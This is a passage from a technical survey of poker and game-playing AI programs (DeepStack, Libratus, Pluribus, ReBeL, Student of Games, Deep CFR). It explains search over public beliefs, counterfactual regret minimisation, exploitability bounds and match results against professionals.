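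DeepStack then updates its lists. If the computed strategy raises with every pair of aces but with only a tenth of its weakest hands, a raise makes those weak hands ten times less likely relative to aces. The opponent's limits become the values the solver calculated for the chosen action. When new shared cards are dealt, DeepStack takes the limits for those cards from its last calculation and removes hands those cards make impossible.

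When the opponent bets, neither list changes. The stored limits already allow for the opponent's best action, so they stay valid whatever the opponent does. DeepStack can therefore start its next calculation from the real pot, whereas earlier programs had to round an unusual bet to a size they had analyzed in advance.

The tree usually stops before the end of the game, so DeepStack needs values for its leaves. Its neural networks take the pot size, the shared cards and both players' ranges, and return a counterfactual value for every hand of each player. A single number per leaf would not work, as the double-scissors game shows. The ranges change with each iteration of CFR, so DeepStack must re-evaluate the leaves each time.

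The researchers trained DeepStack's networks backwards from the end of the game. They generated 10 million random situations with four shared cards, solved each one to the end, and trained a network on the solutions. This took more than 175 processor-years. They then used that network to estimate values at the leaves while solving a million situations with three shared cards, and trained another network on those solutions. They randomised the ranges widely because CFR passes through many strange strategies before it reaches a good one. ReBeL, a 2020 program, learned such values from self-play instead.

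Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the value errors are below ε and each re-solve uses T iterations of CFR, the exploitability of the resulting strategy is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The theorem is the first of its kind for search with a depth limit and hidden information. As in Go, a better evaluator and more computation bring play closer to perfect.

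The version of DeepStack that played the matches departs from the theorem in several ways. Its search tree includes only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in. This reduces each calculation to about 10 million decision points, which one graphics card can solve in under five seconds. The theorem also requires opponent values based on the opponent's best response, but DeepStack uses the values from its own solution because tests on smaller games suggested that this gave less exploitable strategies. When it acts first in a betting round, DeepStack mostly treats its estimate of the opponent's range as correct, which speeds up the calculation but loses the theorem's guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

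An exact best response is infeasible to compute in no-limit hold'em, so the researchers used a test called local best response. In this test, an opponent who knows the program's strategy picks the best action at each point, assuming that nobody will bet again. The opponent's winnings, measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand, are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

| Program | Largest loss the test found |
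|---|---|
| **Hyperborean 2014** | 4,675 |
| **Slumbot 2016** | 4,020 |
| **Act1 2016** | 3,302 |
| **Folding every hand** | 750 |
| **DeepStack** | none |

The test opponent lost at least 350 thousandths of a big blind per hand to DeepStack. The test can find large errors, since three earlier competition programs lost over four times as much to the same opponent as they would have by folding every hand. A cleverer opponent might still find a weakness in DeepStack.

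Another result from the test suggests that many of those errors come from rounding bet sizes. The researchers built a program that treated every hand separately, but they computed its strategy with only one bet size besides all-in. The test could not beat the program using those bets. Against other bet sizes, which the program had to round, it lost up to 2,403 per hand.

### Libratus

Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, keeps the blueprint and improves it during play. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes the program's three parts.

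The first part computes the blueprint with a sampling version of CFR that runs three times faster because it usually skips actions with very negative regret. The blueprint treats every hand separately in the first two betting rounds. It groups the 55 million possible hands in the third round into 2.5 million buckets, and the 2.4 billion in the fourth into 1.25 million.

The second part, nested subgame solving, takes over in the third betting round, or earlier if the rest of the game is small enough. It does not group hands, and it solves the subgame to the end, so it needs no evaluator. Each time the opponent bets, Libratus solves again with the actual bet included. The buckets affect only the payoffs that the opponent can take instead of entering the subgame.

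Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit in a shortened form of hold'em that ends after the second betting round. One player could bet three quarters of the pot, a size missing from the other player's blueprint. The best rounding method was exploitable for 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Re-solving after each such bet reduced that to between 119 and 150, depending on the re-solving method.

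Safe re-solving had existed for three years, but poker programs hadn't adopted it because unsafe solving won more in head-to-head play. Brown and Sandholm traced part of the problem to the payoff the opponent can take for each hand instead of entering the subgame. When this payoff is based on the best response to a poor blueprint, it is often too high, and the program then does little to limit what that hand wins. They instead used an estimate of what the hand would win if both sides played well.

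Such estimates can be good even if the blueprint is poor. In the shortened game, the second player should win about 37 thousandths per hand. A simplified game only 0.02% as large produced strategies that a perfect opponent could beat by 112 thousandths per hand in one seat and 21 in the other, yet its estimate of the second player's winnings was 35 thousandths.

With estimated payments, the refined strategy may be more exploitable than the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm proved a different bound. Let σ* be the least exploitable strategy that the program could reach by changing its play only in the subgames. If every payment is within Δ of the opponent's true value against σ*, then

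exploitability(refined strategy) ≤ exploitability(σ*) + 2Δ

A hand's margin is how far its winnings fall below its payment. The proof applies to a version of re-solving that makes the smallest margin across all hands as large as possible.

The pennies game shows why the payments matter. In equilibrium, player 2 loses 2/3 of a point with either choice. If player 1 uses those values as the payments, the only solution is the equilibrium strategy of choosing heads two thirds of the time, even though the blueprint chose heads only half the time.

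Libratus can also account for mistakes that the opponent must have made to reach the subgame. Against the half-and-half blueprint, player 2 loses 0.5 points more with tails than with heads. Brown and Sandholm call this difference a gift. Player 1 can raise the payment for tails by up to 0.5 without becoming more exploitable, since tails would still be no better than heads. With both payments at −0.5, player 1 maximizes the smallest margin by choosing heads two thirds of the time, and so again reaches equilibrium. In poker, the program can give little weight to a seven and a two of different suits, which the opponent should have folded at the start.

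The table shows exploitability, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, for the larger of two versions of the shortened game. Blueprints with more buckets are better.

| Method | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 30,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blueprint alone** | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| **Unsafe solving** | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| **Re-solving** | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| **Largest smallest margin** | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
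| **Re-solving with estimated payments** | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 |
| **Estimates, gifts and allowance for error** | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Unsafe solving did much better than the older safe methods with the two coarser blueprints, but it made the best blueprint almost ten times more exploitable. It is hard to rely on because a program for the full game cannot check whether unsafe solving is making its strategy worse.

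The method in the last row allows for errors in the estimates. Suppose a program can limit the values of two of the opponent's hands to 0.99 and 9.99, just below payments of 1 and 10, or to 1.01 and 0. Plain re-solving picks the first option because the second exceeds a payment by 0.01. If the payments are only estimates, the second option is clearly better, and the solver can choose it if it treats each payment as a random number around its estimate. Gifts helped less, partly because the program had to divide each one among 1,755 possible sets of shared cards.

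The third part of Libratus improves the blueprint between sessions by computing strategies for bet sizes that opponents used and the blueprint lacked. Carnegie Mellon University described this in its announcement as a way to fix Libratus's own weaknesses. Most programs that learn from opponents instead try to exploit their mistakes, which can leave the program vulnerable if opponents change strategy.

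### Several continuations at each leaf

Libratus always solved to the end of the game, so it could search only when little of the game remained. It needed a detailed blueprint for the early rounds, which took millions of processor-hours to compute. DeepStack could search from the start, but training its networks also took more than a million processor-hours. In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed depth-limited solving, a way to stop the search early that takes less computation. At each leaf of the search, the opponent chooses one of several strategies for the rest of the game, and that choice determines the leaf's value.

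In the double-scissors game, the one-move search fails when every leaf is worth zero. Letting player 2 choose at the leaves between always rock, always paper and always scissors fixes this. Player 2 can't see player 1's move, so the choice must be the same at all three leaves. This restores the original game, and the search finds the mixture of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors.

Brown and colleagues proved that this works in general if the program has followed an equilibrium so far and knows two sets of values:

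- for every leaf, the result of every sensible deterministic strategy that the opponent could follow from there against the program's equilibrium strategy;
- for every hand the opponent could hold at the start of the subgame, its best-response value against that strategy.

Poker has far too many such strategies to consider them all, so the program uses a few. One method is to multiply the blueprint's probability of one kind of action, such as folding, by ten. Against an exact equilibrium strategy, the altered strategy does as well as the original, because an equilibrium mixes only between actions of equal value.

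Small changes like these can be enough. In the double-scissors game, suppose player 2 can keep the equilibrium mixture or shift slightly towards rock, paper or scissors. Against any mistake by player 1, each shifted strategy earns a fraction of what the pure move would earn, so the search still finds 40/40/20. But the search can fail if player 2 lacks an important option. If player 2 can only choose between the equilibrium mixture and always playing paper, the search may settle on always playing scissors, which loses 2 points to rock.

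The opponent chooses a strategy separately for each hand at each leaf, so even a short list of strategies allows many combinations. With ten strategies and 100 information sets at the leaves, there are 10¹⁰⁰. A two-player program that Brown and colleagues built this way beat two leading earlier programs while running on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm (2019) used the same idea in Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit hold'em. A value network like DeepStack's would have needed much more computation here, because its inputs would have had to cover the ranges of all six players.

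1. It computes a blueprint by playing against copies of itself with a sampled form of CFR. This took eight days on a 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.
2. In the first betting round it follows the blueprint, rounding bets that are close to a size it has studied. If an opponent's bet is far from any of these, it searches.
3. In later rounds it searches at every decision, to a limited depth. At the leaves, each player chooses between the blueprint and versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising.
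4. It computes a strategy for every hand it could hold, then plays the action for the hand it has.

Computing all the hands together keeps the strategy balanced between strong hands and bluffs.

Pluribus ran on two processors with less than 128 gigabytes of memory and took about 20 seconds per hand when playing against itself, roughly twice as fast as professionals. AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips in its match against Lee Sedol, and Libratus used 100 processors.

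### The matches against professionals

The table gives each program's average winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as good if the program had no real advantage.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Average win | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepStack** | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 492 | Over 4 standard errors above zero |
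| **Libratus** | 4 heads-up specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | 99.98% significance |
| **Pluribus, one copy** | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 48 | p = 0.028 |
| **Pluribus, five copies** | 2 professionals, one at a time | 10,000 | 32 | p = 0.014 |

A method called AIVAT corrected DeepStack's results for luck. It uses the program's value estimates to estimate how much each deal of the cards, and each random choice by the program, helped or hurt, and subtracts that from the result. The correction is unbiased even if the value estimates are poor. It changed the average from 492 to 486 and reduced the margin of error from 220 to 40.

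The correction matters most for individual players. Martin Sturc finished the match 515 thousandths of a big blind per hand ahead of DeepStack in chips, but after the adjustment he was behind by 70, with a margin of error of 119. Of the 11 players who completed the requested 3,000 hands, DeepStack beat all but Sturc by a statistically significant margin.

DeepStack won by a larger margin than Libratus, but they faced different opponents, so the margins don't show which was stronger. DeepStack's opponents came from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker, played online over four weeks, and competed for three prizes of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars. Two thirds of them didn't finish. Libratus played top specialists in the two-player game for 20 days in January 2017, and they split $200,000 based on their results. Brown and colleagues describe DeepStack's opponents as non-elite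 and note that it never beat the leading earlier programs.

The Libratus match is the strongest evidence that a program had overtaken the best human players at two-player no-limit hold'em. The match doesn't measure exploitability, but the specialists had 20 days and a financial incentive to look for weaknesses.

The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. In the main match it won 48 milli-big-blinds per game, a high rate against 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. But the standard error was 25 milli-big-blinds per game, even after the correction for luck. The researchers tested only whether Pluribus was better than its opponents (a one-tailed test). A two-tailed test would double the p-value to about 0.056, slightly above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

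The other match also favored Pluribus. Darren Elias, who holds the record for World Poker Tour titles according to Carnegie Mellon University, lost 40 per hand to five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson, a six-time winner at the World Series of Poker, lost 25, which wasn't statistically significant on its own. The copies could not deliberately collude, because Pluribus doesn't know who its opponents are and never adapts to them. Together, the two matches make it very likely that Pluribus had an edge over these players, though the size of the edge is uncertain.

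### Public bets and a short list of hands

All three programs rely on two features of poker. First, a player can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards, so a program can list every possibility and give each one a probability. DeepStack's networks return a value for every hand, Libratus needs a payoff for each hand the opponent could hold, and Pluribus computes a strategy for every hand it might have. In a game such as Stratego, where players secretly arrange dozens of pieces, the list would be far too long.

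Second, the betting is public, so all players know which subgame they are in, and only the cards are hidden. Brown and Sandholm's 2017 proof that using estimated payoffs adds at most 2Δ to exploitability assumes no private actions. With hidden moves, as in Fog of War chess, the number of histories a player must consider grows every turn.

In the two-player game, re-solving limits how much any opponent can win, but that limit depends on the accuracy of the values it uses. DeepStack and Libratus both used estimated values and a limited set of bets, so neither has a proven bound on its exploitability in the game it played. Six-player poker lacks even the theoretical guarantee, so Brown and Sandholm's evidence for Pluribus is its results against human players.

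## 2020 to 2026: ReBeL, Student of Games and search over public beliefs

DeepStack's researchers needed poker knowledge to generate realistic random situations for training its value networks. ReBeL (2020), from Facebook AI Research, and Student of Games (2021), largely from DeepMind, instead learn their values through self-play, as AlphaZero does. Both rely on redescribing a game with hidden information as one in which nothing is hidden.

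### The referee game

Brown and colleagues' ReBeL paper describes a simple card game in which two players each receive one of 52 cards in private, then take turns to fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of folding, calling and raising with every card they might hold. The referee then picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for the card the player actually holds.

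After each action, everyone can work out how likely the player is to hold each card. Suppose a player announces that they would always raise with the 12 best cards and a quarter of the time with the other 40. If the referee then raises, the raise probabilities for all 52 cards add up to 12 × 1 + 40 × 0.25 = 22. The probability that the player holds a given card was 1.9% before the raise. It is now 1/22, or 4.5%, for each of the best cards and 1.1% for each of the others.

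Each move is an announcement of 156 probabilities, three for each card. The state of the game consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player could hold. Neither player knows anything that the other doesn't, so this is a game of perfect information.

In the original game nobody announces a strategy. But if both players know each other's strategies, as game theorists usually assume, the announcements add nothing and the two games are strategically identical. One argument for this assumption is that an opponent who plays often enough will eventually work out the strategy. Only the outcome of each random choice stays secret.

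A public belief state is the public record together with these probabilities. In chess, each player has only one possible private state, with a probability of 100%, so the belief version of the game is the same as ordinary chess.

### One value for each set of beliefs

A second example from the same paper shows why the probabilities have to be part of the state. A coin lands heads with probability p, and only player 1 sees it. Player 2 guesses the result and wins if the guess is right. Say the stake is 1 point. Player 1's average result is

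if player 2 guesses heads: 1 − 2p

if player 2 guesses tails: 2p − 1

Player 2 picks whichever is lower, so the subgame is worth 0 to player 1 when p is 0.5 and −0.8 when p is 0.9. In both cases the public situation is the same, with a coin landed and player 2 having to guess, so it doesn't determine the subgame's value by itself. In a longer game, p would depend on what player 1 did earlier. In the coin game that illustrated non-locality, for example, player 1 would stop the game on heads, so p would be 0 by the time player 2 had to guess.

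For a public belief state β, the value to player i when both players follow the strategies π is

Vᵢ(β) = sum over histories h of [probability of h given β] × [average result for player i from h under π]

Once the beliefs are fixed, the rest of the game is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game that begins with a random deal. By the minimax theorem, all of its equilibria have the same value. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that a network that takes only the public history is scoring a position with no well-defined value, and that one that takes a player's private card is using information the opponent can't act on.

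### A value for each hand

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) needs a value for each hand in a belief state, not just one for the whole state, because it updates the strategy for each hand separately. Suppose that in the coin game p is 0.7, so player 2 guesses heads. Player 1 loses 1 point holding heads and wins 1 point holding tails, for an average of −0.4. If player 1 could have left earlier for 0 points, the right choice would have been to leave with heads and stay with tails. Using only the average, player 1 would have left with both.

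The search therefore uses a value for each information set s, which in poker means each hand:

vᵢ(s | β) = max over πᵢ of [sum over h in s of (probability of h given s and the opponent's beliefs) × (average result from h)]

Here player i plays the best strategy πᵢ for that hand, and the other player follows an equilibrium of the subgame. "The opponent's beliefs" means the probabilities in β for the opponent's hands.

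Brown and colleagues proved that these hand values are slopes of the single overall value. When p is above 0.5, the coin game is worth 1 − 2p to player 1, so each percentage point added to the probability of heads lowers that value by 0.02 points. That drop is 0.01 times the 2-point gap between the values of holding tails and holding heads. In principle, a network could therefore learn one number per belief state and a program could recover the hand values. ReBeL doesn't do this, but the researchers suggest it as a way to handle games with billions of possible private states.

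The hand values may not be unique. When p is 0.5, player 2 can guess heads with any probability, and each probability gives player 1 a different pair of values for heads and tails that average to zero. ReBeL's network learns the average of the hand values its searches produce, and the proof shows that this average is also valid.

### How ReBeL trains

AlphaZero's search could in theory run on the belief version of poker. But hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, so a state would contain a probability for each hand of each player, or 2,652 in total. With nine actions to choose from, a single move would contain a probability for each action with each hand, or 11,934 in total. No search could try enough of these moves. ReBeL instead runs CFR on the ordinary version of the game, with cards and bets, and uses beliefs only where the search stops. This works because in two-player zero-sum games the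 belief version is a convex optimisation problem, where gradient ascent leads to the best solution.

Training goes as follows.

1. The program starts from a public belief state, at first the beginning of the game, and builds a tree of the moves that could come next. In poker the tree ends with the current betting round.
2. It runs CFR on this tree. On every iteration it works out the beliefs that the current strategies would produce at each leaf, and the value network returns a value for every hand there.
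3. It averages the value of each hand at the start of the tree over all the iterations, and stores the averages as a training example for the value network. It can also store the average strategies to train a policy network, which gives later searches a better starting point.
4. It picks one iteration at random and plays with that iteration's strategies until it reaches a leaf. One of the players makes a random move a quarter of the time, so that the network also learns about unusual situations.
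5. The beliefs at that leaf become the new starting point, and the program returns to step 2 with a new tree until the game ends.

The last trees in a game contain real payoffs instead of estimates, so accurate values appear first near the end of the game and spread backwards as training continues. Choosing a random iteration in step 4 matters because early iterations of CFR often contain odd strategies, and the network must also value the beliefs those strategies produce.

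Brown and colleagues proved that if every search runs T iterations of CFR, the values at all belief states that could come up in play end up within C/√T of their correct values, where C depends on the game. The proof replaces the neural network with an ideal memory that stores the latest value for every belief state it has seen. A real network has to generalise from examples, and nobody has proved that it will do so accurately.

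### Stopping at a random iteration

During training ReBeL plays both sides, so it knows both strategies and can calculate the beliefs exactly. Against a real opponent it knows only its own strategy, and relying on an estimate of the other player's is risky, as the pennies game showed. For example, if ReBeL is player 2 in the double-scissors game and its search gives player 1 a strategy of 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors, ReBeL could choose paper every time, and an opponent who expected that would always play scissors.

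DeepStack and Libratus handled this problem with gadget games, but ReBeL doesn't need them. At test time it runs the same search as in training, picks a random iteration, and assumes the opponent is playing that iteration's strategy.

The table shows the first five iterations of this procedure in the double-scissors game, with plain regret matching for player 1 and exact values at the leaves.

| Iteration | Player 1's strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Player 2's best reply |
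|---|---|---|
| **1** | 33%, 33%, 33% | Rock |
| **2** | 20%, 80%, 0% | Scissors |
| **3** | 87%, 13%, 0% | Paper |
| **4** | 47%, 19%, 33% | Rock |
| **5** | 51%, 38%, 11% | Paper |

Each reply would be a bad strategy if player 2 always used it. But a program that stops at a random one of the five iterations plays rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, which is the equilibrium. The exact match after only five iterations is luck. The method works in general because player 1's regret is low, which means no fixed move would have done much better than player 1's actual play against the whole series of replies. This makes the mixture of replies hard to exploit. An opponent who knows the algorithm can't take advantage of any one reply without knowing which iteration the program picked.

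For a value network with errors of at most δ, the proof shows that no player can gain more than about

C₁δ + C₂/√T

on average by departing from the resulting strategy, where C₁ and C₂ depend on the game. (The theorem as printed also multiplies the second term by δ. This looks like a slip, since a perfect network would then give perfect play after a single iteration of CFR.) The result has the same form as DeepStack's, and it would apply to DeepStack's networks too.

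A randomly chosen iteration may be one of the first, when the strategy is still poor. ReBeL reduces this risk by using linear CFR, which gives later iterations more weight, and by choosing iteration t with probability proportional to t. The method also has to use the same search in play as in training, so it can't search much longer in matches, as AlphaZero does.

### ReBeL's results

Brown and colleagues first tested ReBeL on Liar's Dice. Players roll dice in secret, then take turns making higher and higher claims about how many dice on the table show a given face, until someone challenges the last claim. The researchers used versions of the game small enough that they could measure exploitability.

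| Version | CFR on the whole game | ReBeL |
|---|---|---|
| **One die each, 4 faces** | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| **One die each, 5 faces** | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| **One die each, 6 faces** | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| **Two dice each, 3 faces** | 0.002 | 0.017 |

ReBeL's figures are upper bounds because the researchers had to estimate its strategy by averaging 1,024 runs. CFR on the whole game is clearly better when the game is small enough for it.

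The ReBeL experiments also used a shortened form of no-limit hold'em in which betting starts in the third round. It has about 200 billion information sets, but the researchers could still measure exploitability for one set of shared cards and chip counts. ReBeL did about as well as 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game, and strong poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations. A value network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful, which is good evidence that self-play mattered, though DeepStack's random situations were more realistic than these.

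In full two-player no-limit hold'em, ReBeL faced two programs that had won the Annual Computer Poker Competition, the local best response test, and Dong Kim, who had lost the least of the four professionals who played Libratus. The table gives ReBeL's average winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Opponent | Average win | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| **BabyTartanian8** | 9 | 4 |
| **Slumbot** | 45 | 5 |
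| **Local best response** | 881 | 94 |
| **Dong Kim** | 165 | 69 |

Kim played 7,500 hands from home, sometimes four at a time, and earned more for better results. ReBeL's win is statistically significant, but 7,500 hands against one player are much weaker evidence than the Libratus match. Libratus had also beaten BabyTartanian8 by 63 thousandths of a big blind per hand, seven times ReBeL's margin.

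ReBeL reached this level with much less poker knowledge than earlier programs. It doesn't group similar hands, and it uses one network for the whole game where DeepStack had several. It also learns the value of going all-in, which earlier programs looked up in a precomputed table. The researchers still chose a short list of bet sizes by hand, but if an opponent bets an amount that isn't on the list, ReBeL adds it to its search.

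The proofs don't cover the version that beat Kim. In standard CFR, the beliefs at a leaf can change sharply between iterations even if the average strategy is settling down, so the network has to be accurate over a very wide range of beliefs. The researchers therefore fed the network beliefs based on the average strategy so far, which changes slowly. They proved that one form of this method converges, but for poker they used a faster approximation that they couldn't prove correct. A network trained with the standard method lost to BabyTartanian8 by 10, while the one trained with the approximation won by 9.

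ReBeL used 90 machines with eight graphics cards each to generate training data, because every iteration of every search has to evaluate all the leaves. During play, it took less than two seconds per hand on average. Brown and colleagues released the code for Liar's Dice but not for poker, partly because ReBeL could help people cheat by working out a strategy for any bet or chip count within seconds.

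### Student of Games

ReBeL's search looks ahead by a fixed amount. That suits poker, where a betting round is short, but in chess and Go a program needs to follow a few lines of play deeply and ignore most of the others. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021; published in *Science Advances* in 2023) describes a program that plays all these kinds of games with one algorithm. Its search, growing-tree CFR, alternates between improving a strategy and enlarging the search tree.

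1. The tree starts with the current public belief state and the states one move later.
2. In the regret phase, the program runs CFR over the whole tree. A network supplies the value of every hand at the leaves.
3. In the expansion phase, it samples private states for the players from the current beliefs and plays down the tree. It chooses half of the moves with the PUCT rule from AlphaZero, which favours moves that look good or that the search has rarely tried, and half with CFR's average strategy so far.
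4. When this line of play leaves the tree, the program adds the new state and returns to step 2.

In chess and Go, Student of Games adds only the most promising new move each time it expands the search tree, since one good move is enough. In games with hidden information it adds every move, because a good strategy may have to mix several of them. In poker it added only ten states per search and ran 100 regret updates for each, while in chess and Go matches it added up to 60,000 states and ran one update for every ten.

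To stay hard to exploit, Student of Games uses a gadget like DeepStack's instead of the policy from a random iteration. DeepStack relied on seeing all of the opponent's actions, which isn't always possible in other games. If the current situation wasn't in the previous search tree, Student of Games solves again from the closest earlier situation that was, expanding only the branch that leads to the current one.

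Each search also has to fit with earlier ones. Two players can safely use strategies from different equilibria, but a single player who switches between equilibria halfway through a game may end up with a combination that belongs to neither. Schmid and colleagues call their training method sound self-play because the gadget keeps each search consistent with the last. The network learns from two sources:

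- **The games themselves.** The strategies that the searches produced become targets for the policy, and the final results become targets for the values.
- **Questions the search asked.** The program stores some of the belief states that it had to ask the network about. It later runs a new search from each one and uses the results as better value targets. These searches raise new questions, and the program keeps between 10% and 20% of them.

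The second source teaches the network about situations that a search considers but that never come up in a game.

Schmid and colleagues proved a limit on exploitability for a program that searches once at the start of the game and then re-solves D times:

exploitability ≤ (5D + 2) × (Fε + NU√(A/T))

Here ε is the largest error in the network's values, F is the largest number of leaves in a tree, N is the number of information sets inside the tree, U is the largest difference in value between two strategies, A is the largest number of actions, and T is the number of iterations per search. More computation and more accurate values lower the limit, which grows only in proportion to the length of the game. Unlike ReBeL's theorem, this one allows a longer search in play than in training.

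Student of Games reports exploitability in two games small enough to measure it, Leduc hold'em and Scotland Yard on a tiny map. Exploitability fell as the network trained, and searching more during play lowered it further.

### Four games with one algorithm

In chess, Student of Games was stronger than Stockfish 8 running on four processor threads with one second per move. That is a modest setting, since Stockfish had a minute per move when AlphaZero beat it in 2017.

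In poker, Student of Games beat a 2019 version of Slumbot by 7 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 3.1 million hands. The 95% margin of error was 3 thousandths, so the advantage is small but statistically significant. ReBeL had beaten Slumbot by 45 thousandths per hand, though perhaps against a different version. A local best response opponent that could only fold or call lost to Student of Games by 434 thousandths per hand. As with DeepStack, this test rules out some large weaknesses but not others.

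The new challenge was Scotland Yard, a board game in which one player, Mr. X, moves secretly around a map of London while detectives try to catch him within 24 rounds. The detectives see what kind of transport he takes but see his location only in certain rounds. Unlike in poker, the players' own moves create much of the hidden information, and a plan may run over many rounds.

The best existing program, PimBot, samples possible locations for Mr. X and runs a tree search on them. Student of Games used 400 simulations per move against PimBot's 10 million and won 55% of their games. PimBot did no better with 10 million simulations than with one million. Strategy fusion may be the reason, since more samples don't remove it, but the researchers didn't test this.

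Student of Games used one algorithm for all its games, which made it weaker than AlphaZero at Go and, by a smaller margin, at chess. With 16,000 simulations, it was more than 1,100 Elo points stronger than Pachi, an older Go program, and the researchers judged it to be at the level of a top amateur or possibly a professional. But it won only 2 of 400 Go games against a version of AlphaZero that used 8,000 simulations and had trained on a similar amount of hardware, a gap of about 920 Elo points.

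Schmid and colleagues suggested that CFR is less efficient than AlphaZero's tree search when nothing is hidden. Each AlphaZero simulation updates one path through the tree, while each CFR update goes through every state in the tree. Because the tree grows during the search, doubling the number of iterations roughly quadruples the work. In the Go match, adding 16,000 states with one CFR update for every ten would mean about 13 million state updates per move. They didn't test this explanation separately, but the arithmetic makes it plausible.

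### Cheaper training and faster search

Later researchers have tried to reduce the computation these programs need. In 2026, Li and Huang introduced TurboReBeL, which, according to the paper's title, speeds up belief learning for large games 250-fold. If that holds for full no-limit hold'em, a small research group could run training that previously needed 720 graphics cards.

The same researchers also sped up the search. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) splits each CFR iteration into seven stages and runs them in parallel on five processor threads and one graphics card. It uses TurboReBeL's method to train the network that values the leaves. An iteration took around 50 milliseconds on a no-limit hold'em tree with more than a billion histories. After the first betting round, iterations were 3.3 to 3.4 times faster than on a single thread. Given the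 same amount of time, its strategy was about one-seventh as exploitable as one from PokerRL, an open-source solver.

Much of the speed comes from discarding bad actions before the search. Several networks estimate a range for the value of each action, and the program drops an action if the top of its range is below the bottom of another action's range. The program ran on a single desktop machine, whereas Libratus needed a supercomputer during its match.

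In *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek and Lisý (2026) took an approach closer to MuZero, which learns its own model of a game instead of searching with the rules. Their program, LAMIR, learns a model for games with hidden information and uses it to look ahead. With a large enough network, the model matched the game's real structure. A smaller network learned a simplified version, and searching in it still improved already trained agents, even in large games. A simplified model can group private states together, so the search may have far fewer to consider.

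### What belief-based search assumes

Belief-based search treats both players' strategies as common knowledge. This is true during training, because one program plays both sides. In a match, the beliefs are based on the program's model of a good opponent, and the real opponent may play very differently. ReBeL's random iteration and the gadget in Student of Games keep the program safe in that case, but these guarantees hold only for two-player zero-sum games.

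Like the earlier poker programs, ReBeL and Student of Games need a list of private states short enough to write out. Brown and colleagues say such a list is impossible to write out in Recon Chess, a form of chess in which players can't see the opponent's pieces and must scout for them, because the players have very little knowledge in common. Li and Huang give a similar reason why their method of grouping hands doesn't extend to dark chess.

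Schmid and colleagues suggested replacing the full list of possible states with a model that samples a few of them. Searches in Fog of War chess and Stratego have since had to work without the full list.

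## 2019 to 2026: learning equilibrium play without search

Search over public beliefs requires a list of every private state a player could be in. In Stratego, where each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, that list would have about 10³³ entries. A program can avoid the list by training a network that takes what one player has seen and returns a probability for each action, then playing from those probabilities without searching during the game. Training such a network to approach an equilibrium is difficult.

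### Why plain self-play goes round in circles

In reinforcement learning, a program plays many games and makes the actions that led to good results more likely. AlphaZero showed how well this can work with self-play in games where nothing is hidden. In games with hidden information, the best reply to the current strategy may itself be a terrible strategy. In the double-scissors game, a program that always learned the best reply to its latest copy would cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever.

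Learning more gradually doesn't fix this. Suppose the program starts by playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. After each round it multiplies the probability of every action a by e^q(a), where q(a) is the action's average result against a copy of itself, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rock climbs to 72% after three updates, paper to 86% after seven, scissors to 87% after ten, and rock again to 98% after fourteen. The swings get wider, and the strategy gets further from the equilibrium of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors.

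The strategies produced by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) also cycle, but their average converges. That average is easy to store in a table but not in a network, so a program that uses a network has to train a second one to imitate the average or keep old copies of the first. Some researchers replaced CFR's tables with networks and accepted this extra work, while others changed the learning rule so that the latest strategy converges without averaging.

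### Deep CFR

*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) took the first route. Earlier poker programs had saved memory by grouping similar hands, but choosing good groups requires some knowledge of how to play them. Deep CFR uses a neural network to do the grouping. Each iteration works as follows.

1. The program samples many partial walks through the game by external sampling, which tries every action for only one player. At each information set, a network estimates the regrets and regret matching turns them into probabilities.
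2. It stores the regrets it measured on these walks in a memory.
3. It trains a new network from scratch to predict the average of all the regrets stored so far.

Regret matching depends only on the ratios between regrets, so average regrets work as well as total regrets. After the last iteration, the program trains a separate policy network on the strategies from all iterations, giving more weight to later ones.

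Continuing to train the old network instead of starting from scratch made the final strategy about 50% more exploitable. Exploitability rose by about the same amount when the program followed ordinary regret matching and played every action equally often if no regret was positive, instead of choosing the action with the highest regret. The memory held 40 million information sets per player. When it was full, the program had to discard entries at random, because discarding the oldest made exploitability rise again.

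The researchers tested Deep CFR on flop hold'em, a two-player limit game that ends after the second betting round. The game has more than a billion information sets, but the network had only 98,948 parameters. Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 37 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 47 for neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), an earlier method that learns replies to its own average strategy. These figures sum the losses in both seats, so averaging over seats would halve them. Deep CFR did about as well as ordinary CFR with hands sorted into 3.6 million groups.

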